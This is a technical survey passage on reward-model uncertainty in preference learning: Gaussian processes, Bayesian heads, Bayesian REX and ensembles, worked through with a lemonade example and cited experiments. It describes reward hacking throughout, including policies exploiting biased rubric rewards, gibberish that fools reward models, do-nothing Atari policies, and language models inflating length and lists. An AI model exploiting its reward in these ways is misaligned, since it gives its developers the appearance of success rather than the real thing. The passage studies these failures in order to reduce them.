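Rewards based on written rubrics show the same patterns, although a language model applies the criteria and no one needs to fit a function to preferences. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the rubric score of a policy trained on medical rubrics kept rising, reaching 72%, while its score on a separate set of health questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined.

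*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in rubric-based rewards. In nearly every run, the policy increased its use of the favored shortcut by at least 40% within 100 steps of starting to exploit it. The exception was a rigid format that the small policy could hardly produce even when prompted to. This fits the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which suggests that an overrated response takes over slowly if the policy almost never writes it.

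*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested leading reward models on text far outside any preference data. The models gave random strings low scores, but an optimizer found meaningless text that they scored above good answers from GPT-5. Low scores on a random sample of unfamiliar text are therefore weak evidence that an optimizer can't exploit the model with such text.

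### Changing only the model class

Almost none of these experiments changed the model class while keeping the labels and the optimizer fixed. Tien and colleagues changed the size of a network. McKinney and colleagues came closer with their average of five networks, but they trained each reward model alongside its own first agent, so the labels differed too. Bewley and colleagues' comparison of trees with networks on flying tasks has the same problem. Kalra and Brown's CartPole test, in which a soft tree and a neural network both failed at the edge of the track, is a partial exception.

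The Feeding task would be good for a cleaner test. The reward predicted by a tree trained on the same 52,326 preferences would probably level off near the mouth, but nobody has measured whether the robot would then keep the spoon in front of the patient's head.

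## Gaussian processes and Bayesian linear models

A standard Gaussian process would probably give the robot a reason to bring the spoon back from behind the patient's head, whereas a tree probably would not. Where labels are scarce, the Gaussian process's score returns to an average value, so a spoon far behind the head would score lower than one at the mouth.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. An ordinary normal distribution describes one uncertain number by its mean and variance. A Gaussian process, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains, describes a whole uncertain function by a mean function m and a covariance function k, also known as the kernel. In a reward model, m(s) is the expected reward of state s before any labels arrive. The kernel k(s, s′) is the covariance between the rewards of two states, which sets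 how much learning one reward changes the estimate of the other. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(s, s′) = v² exp(−‖s − s′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here v is the prior standard deviation of the reward at any state, and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how quickly the correlation between rewards falls with distance. The rewards at two states one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. The correlation falls to 0.14 at two length-scales and 0.0003 at four.

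### Fitting the process to preferences

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, start from a mean of zero everywhere. They assume that people perceive each reward with a normal error of standard deviation σ, which gives

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The curve has nearly the same S-shape as the Bradley-Terry model's.

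Bayes' rule turns the prior and the labels into a posterior distribution over rewards, but this posterior has no exact formula. Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a normal distribution. The center is the most probable list of rewards, and the covariance comes from how sharply the log-probability curves there. To find the center, they minimize

− Σ log Φ((r(preferred) − r(rejected)) / (√2 σ)) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f

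where f lists the rewards of the compared states and K holds the kernel values between them. The first term is the usual loss on the labels, and the second penalizes rewards that the prior makes improbable. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct states, so twice as many states take eight times as long.

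The score of any state is then a weighted sum over the compared states:

r(s) = Σ βᵢ k(s, sᵢ)

Far from every compared state, all the kernel values are close to zero, so the score returns to the prior mean of zero. The error bar, the posterior standard deviation of the reward, returns to its prior width v.

Each label raises the preferred state's weight β and lowers the rejected state's by the same amount, so the weights sum to zero. This usually places the prior mean somewhere in the middle of the labeled rewards. A zero-mean process therefore tends to score an unfamiliar state like a middling familiar one, although no label compared them. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends this method to people who can't tell similar options apart or who have several conflicting goals.

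### A score that comes back down

For the lemonade, suppose that the rewards of the four tasted glasses are known exactly, the length-scale is one spoon, and the prior mean is the average labeled reward, 1.5. De Ath, Fieldsend and Everson (2020), in *What do you Mean?*, give the standard formulas for this case:

score = m + kᵀK⁻¹(f − m)

variance = v² − kᵀK⁻¹k

where k now lists the kernel values between the new glass and the tasted ones. Solving for the weights gives

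r(x) = 1.5 − 2.12 e^(−x²/2) + 1.27 e^(−(x−1)²/2) − 1.27 e^(−(x−2)²/2) + 2.12 e^(−(x−3)²/2)

| Spoons of sugar | 3 | 3.25 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 3.07 | 2.63 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Error bar, as a share of its prior width | 0% | 16% | 71% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The score rises a little past the third spoon and peaks near 3.25, because functions that are likely under this kernel rarely turn abruptly. An optimizer that pours 3.25 spoons gets 2.75 under truth A, close to the best possible 3, and 3.25 under truth B, where ten spoons would have earned 10. It chooses this cautious amount even though the score includes no penalty for uncertainty.

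The caution depends on how the optimizer searches. Best-of-N will find the peak if it draws enough glasses near it. But the score is flat to about seven decimal places around nine spoons, so a machine that started there and adjusted the sugar in small steps would be about as stuck as it would be on the tree's plateau.

### When average looks good

Add salt as a second feature with the same length-scale. Since nobody tasted salt, t spoons of it pull the score toward the mean:

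r(x, t) = 1.5 + e^(−t²/2) × (r(x) − 1.5)

A glass with three spoons of sugar and one of salt scores 2.41, below the 3 it scores without salt, so the machine leaves the salt out. Now suppose only one spoon of sugar is left. Of the glasses that were tasted, the best one the machine can still make scores 1. Adding five spoons of salt to that glass raises its score to 1.5, so the machine pours in all the salt it can.

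A Gaussian process's predictions return to the mean away from labeled data, so unfamiliar states look like an improvement whenever every labeled state within reach is worse than average. An agent in a bad situation is exactly the one that should not experiment, at least if most unfamiliar states are harmful.

A lower prior mean solves this problem. If the mean is 0, which is the score of plain lemonade, adding salt lowers the score of the one-spoon glass, so the machine serves it unsalted. De Ath and colleagues compared prior means for choosing experiments by Bayesian optimization. Standard software rescales the data before fitting, which in effect sets the prior mean to the average result so far. On ten synthetic problems, setting it to the worst result so far was consistently the best choice with five or more dimensions, because it kept the search near points already known to be good. On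 two real-world problems, no choice was clearly best.

The argument for a low mean seems stronger for reward models than for Bayesian optimization, where a bad guess wastes one experiment and the result corrects the model. A frozen reward model is not corrected while a policy trains on it.

### The kernel is also an assumption

Engineers can change the extrapolation by changing the mean or the kernel, without touching the labels. *Leveraging Prior Mean Models for Faster Bayesian Optimization of Particle Accelerators* (2024) illustrates a prior mean that varies from place to place, to which the prediction reverts where there are no local data. With a mean of x, the lemonade process would reproduce truth B exactly. The table shows some other choices that all match the four labeled rewards:

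| Prior | Score at 10 spoons | Spoons poured | True reward under A | True reward under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-scale 1, mean 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Length-scale 1, mean 0 | 0 | 3.05 | 2.95 | 3.05 |
| Length-scale 1, mean 3 | 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Length-scale 2, mean 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Linear kernel | 10 | 10 | −4 | 10 |

Chu and Ghahramani choose the kernel's settings by maximizing the evidence, which is the probability of the labels averaged over everything the prior allows. This is a principled way to fit the labeled region, but it also determines how far the trend continues outside that region. The lemonade rewards lie on a straight line, which favors long length-scales. If v is fitted too, a length-scale of 2 makes the four rewards about 2.5 times as probable as a length-scale of 1. So maximizing the evidence would move the machine from 3.25 spoons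 to 4.5 or more, even if truth A is correct.

The last row uses the kernel

k(s, s′) = v² φ(s) · φ(s′)

where φ(s) is the list of features. A Gaussian process with this kernel is Bayesian linear regression, that is, a linear reward model whose weights have independent normal priors with standard deviation v. Two very sweet glasses now have a high covariance however far they are from the data, so nothing pulls the score back to the mean.

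### Gaussian processes against linear rewards

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) compared Gaussian-process and linear reward models on robots. Both methods selected the comparisons whose answers should be most informative. In two simulated tasks, the true reward was either linear or a quadratic polynomial. The Gaussian process predicted preferences better on quadratic rewards, where the linear model's results varied widely. The linear model learned faster on linear rewards, but the Gaussian process could match it.

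Ten people then taught a real robot a kind of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores, from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the targets' locations, and it could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each method used 15 questions. Afterwards the robot took the shot that each learned reward scored highest, and the person rated that shot from 1 to 9.

| Method | Accuracy on new comparisons | Rating of the shot |
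|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

A reward that is linear in speed and angle is always highest at a corner of the range, so the robot couldn't aim for a target in the middle. With a Gaussian process reward, it could, but the Gaussian process predicted preferences more accurately than the linear model only when the questions were well chosen. Each person's accuracy was measured on only five test questions.

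This is good evidence that a flexible reward can be learned from few labels when there are two features. The robot could ask about shots from anywhere in its range, so this doesn't test extrapolation. Bıyık and colleagues warn that the method becomes slow with many features.

One detail of their method does affect extrapolation. To settle the constant that preferences leave undetermined, they alter the squared-exponential kernel so that one arbitrary reference state always has a reward of zero. Because the prior mean is also zero, states far from the data get the same score as the reference state. Their argument that the change introduces no assumption is therefore true only for the labels. With plain lemonade as the reference, the machine pours 3.05 spoons, and with the three-spoon glass it pours 3.8, matching the rows of the table with means of 0 and 3.

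### Error bars that grow in a straight line

A Bayesian linear model extends its fitted slope to states far from the labeled data, but it also gives an error bar that widens with distance from that data. Subtracting a few error bars from the score often doesn't stop an optimizer from moving farther away.

Suppose about 330 tastings have put the weight on sugar at 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A glass with x spoons then scores x, with an error bar of 0.1x. The lower bound, k error bars below the score, is

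x − k × 0.1x = x(1 − 0.1k)

With k = 2, the bound is 0.8x, which is still highest at ten spoons. The same is true for any k below 10. If k is above 10, the bound falls with each spoon, so the machine would serve plain lemonade. No value of k makes it stop at three spoons, even though every taster tended to prefer three.

Under truth A, the score at ten spoons is too high by 14 error bars, and more tastings of the same four glasses make this worse. Four times as many tastings would halve the standard deviation, and k would then have to exceed 20.

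Salt behaves differently. Its weight still has its prior mean of 0 and, say, its prior standard deviation of 1, so t spoons contribute a lower bound of −kt. This falls at once for any positive k. In general, moving a distance t in direction u changes the lower bound, measured from a reference point, by

t × (w · u − k√(uᵀCu))

where w is the average weight vector and C is the posterior covariance of the weights. Distance only multiplies the bracket and never changes its sign. An untested direction is unattractive from the start, while a well-tested direction stays attractive however far the optimizer goes. This is why pessimistic maximum likelihood left out the salt but still poured ten spoons.

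Neural networks have the same problem. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, start from the result that a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain far from its training data. They replace the trained weights with a normal distribution around them, using the Laplace approximation. For two classes, the predicted probability is then approximately

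σ(average score / √(1 + (π/8) × variance of the score))

where σ is the logistic function. Far from the data, the average score grows linearly and the variance grows quadratically, so the ratio approaches a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence therefore stays below 100%, and that it is enough to treat only the last layer this way.

But a limit below 100% can still be very high. In the lemonade model, the average score divided by its standard deviation is always 10. As a glass gets sweeter, the formula's ratio approaches 16, so the chance that people prefer it to a plain one levels off at 99.99999%.

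The experiments also gave mixed results. Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks on four collections of images, then tested them on random noise with pixel values 2,000 times the usual size. With ten classes, a network with no basis for choosing should have a confidence of about 10%. For the network trained on small photographs, the last-layer method lowered average confidence on noise from 98.7% to 17.4%. For the one trained on handwritten digits, it lowered confidence only from 100% to 99.9%. An approximation over all layers, which takes more compute, lowered the digit network's confidence to 55.6%. Kristiadi's team had tuned the prior partly to give low confidence on ordinary noise images, which probably made these tests easier.

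In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), the same team adds a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, as if new ReLU units kept switching on further out. The error bar then grows like x^1.5 and eventually exceeds any straight line. If it were 0.1 × x^1.5 for the lemonade, the lower bound with k = 3 would peak at 4.9 spoons, so the machine would stop before ten. The added variance is negligible near the data by design, which preserves the network's accuracy there but also means we can't tell from the labels how large the variance should be.

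### Bayesian REX

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) used a Bayesian last layer to check policies for reward hacking. Its method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns from ranked demonstrations, in this case 12 mediocre ones (66 pairs) for each of five Atari games.

A neural network first learns to summarize each screen in 64 features. It trains on the rankings and on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen or working out which action the player took. The method then freezes the network and treats the reward as linear in these features:

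R(trajectory) = w · (sum of the features over its steps)

Bayesian REX computes the sums only once, so testing a new weight vector takes just a few multiplications. It draws weight vectors from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which visits each region of possible weights in proportion to its probability. Drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Earlier Bayesian methods for learning rewards from demonstrations had to solve the game again for every candidate reward, which would have taken more than ten hours per sample.

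The learned rewards extrapolated well. Policies trained on the average reward outscored the best demonstration in all five games. In Breakout, they averaged 391 points, compared with 32 for the best demonstration.

To measure risk, Brown and colleagues computed a policy's return under every sampled reward and took the 5th percentile as a lower bound. The policies they evaluated included some that cheat by doing nothing. One survives in Beam Rider until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps, and another never releases the ball in Breakout.

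| Policy | Average predicted return | Lower bound | Actual game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, weakest trained policy | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
| Beam Rider, strongest trained policy | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, weakest trained policy | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Breakout, does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout, trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |

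The first two policies for Beam Rider, and the weakest one for Breakout, came from partial training on the real game score.

In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing had the highest average return but a poor lower bound. The linear model's error bars caught this because the demonstrations provided little evidence about the reward for doing nothing. Assuming returns under the posterior are roughly normal, this policy's average return is only a tenth of its standard deviation, so every extra step makes its bound worse. The strongest trained policy's average return is 3.6 times its standard deviation.

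The Breakout results are less reassuring. The do-nothing policy had a slightly better bound than the weakest trained policy, even though the trained policy scored some points. The best policy in the game had the lowest bound, so anyone choosing policies by this bound would have rejected it. It hit upper layers of bricks that no demonstration had reached, and the rankings couldn't rule out that hitting them was bad.

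Brown and colleagues fixed both errors by adding two more labels. They ranked one game played by the best policy above all the demonstrations and one game played by the do-nothing policy below them. The best policy's bound rose to 289.1, and the do-nothing policy's fell to −13.5.

These tests used the bound only to evaluate finished policies. Training a policy to maximize the bound would be a harder test, because optimization could find behavior that all the sampled reward functions score too highly. The frozen features also limit how the sampled functions can differ, just as no set of weights can give lava and dirt different rewards if both have the same features.

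### Bayesian heads on language models

The same construction fits a language model with a linear head. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes a version that freezes the language model and puts a normal prior on the head's weights. With z for a response's hidden vector, the Laplace approximation gives

error bar = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = Σ c (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the labels, z⁺ and z⁻ are the vectors of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ is the strength of the prior. The factor c is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, so labels count most when p is near 1/2. This head ranked above the ensembles it was compared with in most of the paper's settings.

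Following 2025 work on choosing which responses to label, the paper's implementation drops the factor c because recomputing it after every new label is slow. Since c = p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, dropping it at least halves the error bars wherever the labels outweigh the prior. With the lemonade labels, the error bars would be 3.3 times too narrow. An engineer can compensate by multiplying all the error bars by a constant, but the right constant differs between directions.

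The error bar also describes a single score, while the labels concern differences between scores. In the lemonade model, glasses with nine and ten spoons score 9 ± 0.9 and 10 ± 1. Both errors come from the same weight, so the ten-spoon glass scores higher by 1 ± 0.1. *RewardUQ* would still count the comparison as uncertain, because the two intervals overlap.

Linear error bars may restrain language models better than they restrain the lemonade machine. Hong and colleagues found that hidden vectors from the same model all have roughly the same length, so an optimizer can't move ten times further in a familiar direction. It has to change direction, and if no labeled pair differed in the new direction, the error bar widens at once. The danger remains for qualities, such as response length, that the labels covered thoroughly but only over a narrow range.

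Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) also change the prior in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their model turns the hidden vector into a list of non-negative factors and multiplies them by non-negative weights. Both the factors and the weights have probability distributions with priors that favor values near zero, so only a few factors should matter for any response. Unlike Bayesian REX, their method trains the language model together with these distributions.

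On pairs designed so that the worse response is longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.488 for an ordinary reward model and 0.123 for theirs. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on a larger version of their reward model. In a blind test on 50 pairs of responses, two human experts preferred the trained model's response 51% of the time and the original model's 31%, and rated the rest as ties.

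These results are encouraging, but they may come more from the preference for small weights than from the uncertainty. In about a quarter of the test pairs, the factors alone would have ranked the wrong response higher, and near-zero weights corrected the ranking. The human test also compared the trained model with the untrained one, so it doesn't show how much better the policy was than one trained on an ordinary reward model. The score also still extrapolates linearly in the factors.

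## Ensembles of reward models

A Bayesian linear head gets its error bars from a formula. Engineers more often train an ensemble of several reward models, called members, on the same preferences and check how much their scores differ.

An ensemble needs something that makes its members differ. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a random final layer and trained it on its own random half of the comparisons. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) saves compute by sharing one 2-billion-parameter language model among ten heads, which have only 20,480 trainable weights in total. Other engineers freeze the language model and train a separate adapter for each member. An adapter is a small correction to the frozen weights, often with less than 1% as many parameters.

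Training pushes every member toward the same reward gaps on states the labels cover, but elsewhere the members can still differ because of their random starting weights. Strong disagreement about a state therefore suggests that no label covered it, but agreement doesn't show that one did. For example, the trees in a forest disagree no more about ten spoons of sugar than about three.

### What averaging removes

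An engineer can average the members to get a better score, or use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that the two depend on different parts of the error. Suppose the error of member j is c + uⱼ, where c is the same for all J members and uⱼ is independent of everything else. Then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

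expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

where disagreement is the mean squared difference between the members' scores and their average. Adding members shrinks the errors they make separately. It does nothing about the shared error c, which doesn't appear in the disagreement at all.

Averaging shrank the false peaks in McKinney and colleagues' two-room grid because the networks didn't share those errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect shared errors from the members' scores alone, because adding any function to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If five reward models all score ten spoons of sugar near 10, they are right under truth B and about 14 too high under truth A, but they disagree with each other by the same amount in both cases.

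*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes growing ensembles, assuming bounded rewards, a KL penalty and members drawn independently from the same training procedure. As the number of members n grows, the true reward from optimizing their average approaches the true reward from optimizing the average of every reward model the procedure could produce. The gap shrinks like 1/√n. If that limiting average is biased, so is the resulting policy. For lemonade networks with one bend at three spoons, the weight *a* averages zero, so the average reward model is a straight line and a huge ensemble behaves like the linear reward model.

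### Mean, worst case and variance

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores of k members. With r̄(s) for the average score of state s, the rules are

mean: r̄(s)

worst case: the lowest of r₁(s), …, r_k(s)

variance rule: r̄(s) − λ × (1/k) Σ (rᵢ(s) − r̄(s))²

The mean doesn't account for disagreement among the members. The worst case, which takes the lowest member's score, prevents overrating as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the state. In the variance rule, λ sets how much disagreement lowers the score.

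The worst case and the variance are meaningful only if the members share a zero point. Preference labels don't determine the constant added to all of a model's scores, so two members could agree on every comparison while one scores every glass 5 points higher than the other. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore add a small penalty on (r(preferred) + r(rejected))², which pulls the average score of each pair toward zero. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compared score differences between responses, where any constant cancels, and found that the members of its ensemble still disagreed, so constants alone did not explain the disagreement.

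In the lemonade example, suppose five networks of the form x + a × max(0, x − 3) finish training with a = −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. All five score plain lemonade at 0 and fit the labels equally well.

| Spoons of sugar | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 3 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Average score | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Highest score | 3 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
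| Truth A | 3 | 1 | −1 | −4 |

Past the third spoon, the average rises by 1 per spoon and the worst case by 0.8, so the machine pours ten spoons under either rule. The variance rule gives

x − 0.02λ(x − 3)²

which is highest at 3 + 25/λ spoons. With λ = 1 that would be 28 spoons, so the machine stops only at its limit of ten. With λ = 10 it pours 5.5, which earns 0.5 under truth A and 5.5 under truth B. Some software divides the variance by k − 1 instead of k, which moves the peak to 3 + 20/λ, or 5 spoons when λ = 10. Held-out tastings of the same four drinks can't help anyone choose λ, because the variance is zero at every one of them.

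Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean score. Here the standard deviation grows linearly past the third spoon, so the machine pours ten spoons if the multiple is below about 7 and three if it is above.

Truth A corresponds to a = −2, which is 14 standard deviations from the members' average. Adding more members of the same kind would hardly help. If a were normally distributed with this spread, an engineer would have to train more than a trillion networks, on average, to find one whose score decreases after the third spoon. The members share a model class and labels and have similar starting weights, so they extrapolate in nearly the same way.

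### How far ensembles reduced overoptimization

Coste and colleagues tested their rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled pairs of responses from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. In one dataset, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. The proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The five members of each ensemble trained on the same labels and differed only in the starting weights of the head and the order of the data.

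The experiments used best-of-N with N up to 12,500 and proxy reward models with 44 million parameters. All the ensemble rules beat the average single reward model, raising final gold scores by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean rule still led to overoptimization, but the worst-case and variance rules did not.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The worst-case and variance rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

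Disagreement among the members helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on the mean, but only to about 1.2 times when it trained on the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean was apparently finding responses that some members overrated and others didn't.

These are good results for so little compute, since four or five members were enough. But the setup probably favors ensembles, because the wrong labels were random and the members couldn't learn a consistent mistake from them. Real labelers can share a preference, such as for longer answers, and every member then learns it.

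### Helping or Herding?

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and also varied the pretraining. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each one five times per task, producing 25 reward models for each task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries and of dialogue, the accuracies within each set of 25 had a standard deviation of at most 0.8 percentage points.

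The reward models agreed much less after optimization. When one with 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 higher than an average summary. The gain was 1.96 under other reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and 1.68, about a quarter less than the original 2.21, under those pretrained with a different seed.

Different pretraining seeds make a better ensemble because members with the same pretrained model start with the same hidden vectors, so they tend to transfer a label to the same unlabeled responses. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five by how often the selected response beat one from the starting policy. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences:

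| Task and size of each member | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, mean | Pretraining seeds, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.2% |

Changing what made the members differ usually mattered more than changing how their scores were combined. Using the worst-case score beat using the mean only with the smallest members, which probably made large, separate errors more often.

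Reinforcement learning moved the policy further and showed a bigger difference. This table gives the judge's average score on dialogue, with members of 220 million parameters and the mean rule:

| KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning seeds | Pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The scores in all three columns eventually fall, but those of the ensemble with different pretraining seeds hold up longest. At the weakest penalty, subtracting one standard deviation from this ensemble's average lowered the score from 1.22 to 0.64. The judge's scores may also be too high, because it was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble members. Scores from a second judge, a prompted language model that was not trained on those preferences, showed more overoptimization among the 3-billion-parameter models.

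Pretraining five language models is expensive, and few engineers can do it. Most use cheaper ensembles, which helped less here.

### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for exploits that even the pretraining ensembles missed, and found five:

- Dialogue answers turned into lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data were lists, but the share rose to roughly half for the policy trained on the ensemble.
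- Summaries became twice as long, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- Summaries copied much longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became very short.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a summary that states less has less to get wrong.

Policies trained on the individual members changed in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves responses into regions where all the members extrapolate wrongly in the same way. Ensembles measure uncertainty well when it is unclear which response is better, but they underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. This explanation best fits the habit of writing lists, since the labels showed no overall preference for lists. The longer summaries come partly from an amplified preference in the labels.

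Changing the pretraining seed leaves the architecture and the source of the text the same, so it is not surprising that some errors survived. Afrin and Shihab measured how much correlation costs. If J members have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members. In their tests on language models, a panel of four judges was worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

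In another test, a very weak language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems, and five judges scored them. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and choosing by the worst-case score gave one for 10.8%. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 36.7% of the problems. No rule tested clearly beat the mean. Compared with using one judge, using all five reduced how much the winning score overstated quality and gave slightly more correct answers. The test covered only one task and had few correct answers to find, so it could have missed modest differences between the rules.

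### Heads, adapters and dropout

*RewardUQ* compared ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, Bayesian linear heads and dropout as ways of measuring a language reward model's uncertainty. Dropout scores a response several times while randomly switching off some of the network's features. The language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but *RewardUQ* tested the adapter ensembles and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion because these methods need more computing power.

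Each method gave every response an interval of plausible scores. A prediction counted as confident if the intervals of the two responses didn't overlap, and methods ranked higher if their correct predictions were confident and their wrong ones weren't. The Bayesian head usually ranked best, but the ensemble of heads ranked above it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons.

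The starting model made the biggest difference. A Bayesian head and an ensemble of heads both leave the language model frozen, so they depend on the features it already has. Both did much better when they started from an existing reward model trained on 26 million comparisons than from a general language model. When they started from a general model, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the features.

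*RewardUQ* did not optimize any policy against these reward models. Its rankings show which method gives useful intervals on a fixed benchmark, where an error that all the heads share may seldom come up. The strong results from existing reward models also don't show whether the intervals would stay useful during policy optimization, because heads on a frozen model share all its features.

### Making the members differ

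Several methods are designed to keep ensemble members from becoming too similar. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adds a training penalty that keeps its heads from collapsing to a single solution. In *RewardUQ*, a similar penalty holds each head near its random starting weights. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) tests every member on the newest labels before each round of training and restarts the worst ones from random weights. Such measures may not always be necessary, as *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that different seeds alone produced diverse reward functions.

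Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapter ensembles measured uncertainty poorly, and suspected that the members were too similar. Each adapter contains a thin matrix with r rows. Stacking the matrices of five members gives a matrix of rank r if they are identical and 5r if all their rows are independent. Rank is hard to optimize, so the training favors a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, relative to the matrix's overall size. They report better uncertainty estimates and less overoptimization when they also penalized uncertain responses. However, members with different weights can still give the same scores to unlabeled responses.

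The amount of diversity in an ensemble is an assumption. If the five lemonade networks had a = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, they would fit the labels equally well, but the worst-case rule would stop at three spoons and the variance rule with λ = 1 would stop at 3.25. Under truth B, stopping there would lose 7 and 6.75 points of reward, respectively. The networks' disagreement about ten spoons depends on how widely the engineer scattered the starting weights, and the tasters' labels provide no evidence about how wide that scatter should be.

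Mixing model classes gives an ensemble different extrapolations without anyone having to choose a spread for the weights. For example, the linear model, the tree and the Gaussian process with a length-scale of 1 and a mean of 1.5 score ten spoons at 10, 3 and 1.5 respectively.

| Rule | Five similar networks | Linear model, tree and Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 spoons | 10 spoons |
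| Worst case | 10 spoons | any amount from 3 to 3.5 |
| Variance, λ = 1 | 10 spoons | about 3.5 |
| Variance, λ = 10 | 5.5 spoons | about 3.1 |

The mixed ensemble is cautious because its members disagree strongly about sweet drinks, even though only the Gaussian process lowers its score after the third spoon. The mean score is not similarly cautious, because the linear model's slope outweighs the other two. The engineer still has to choose which model classes to include. Under truth B, the caution reduces the reward by at least 6.5.

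Researchers have tested milder mixtures on language models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which combines reward models with language models, concludes that each model's weight should depend on its correlation with the others as well as its own quality. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked language models from four families whether an answer to a math problem was correct, and trained the policy on the average log-probability of "Yes".

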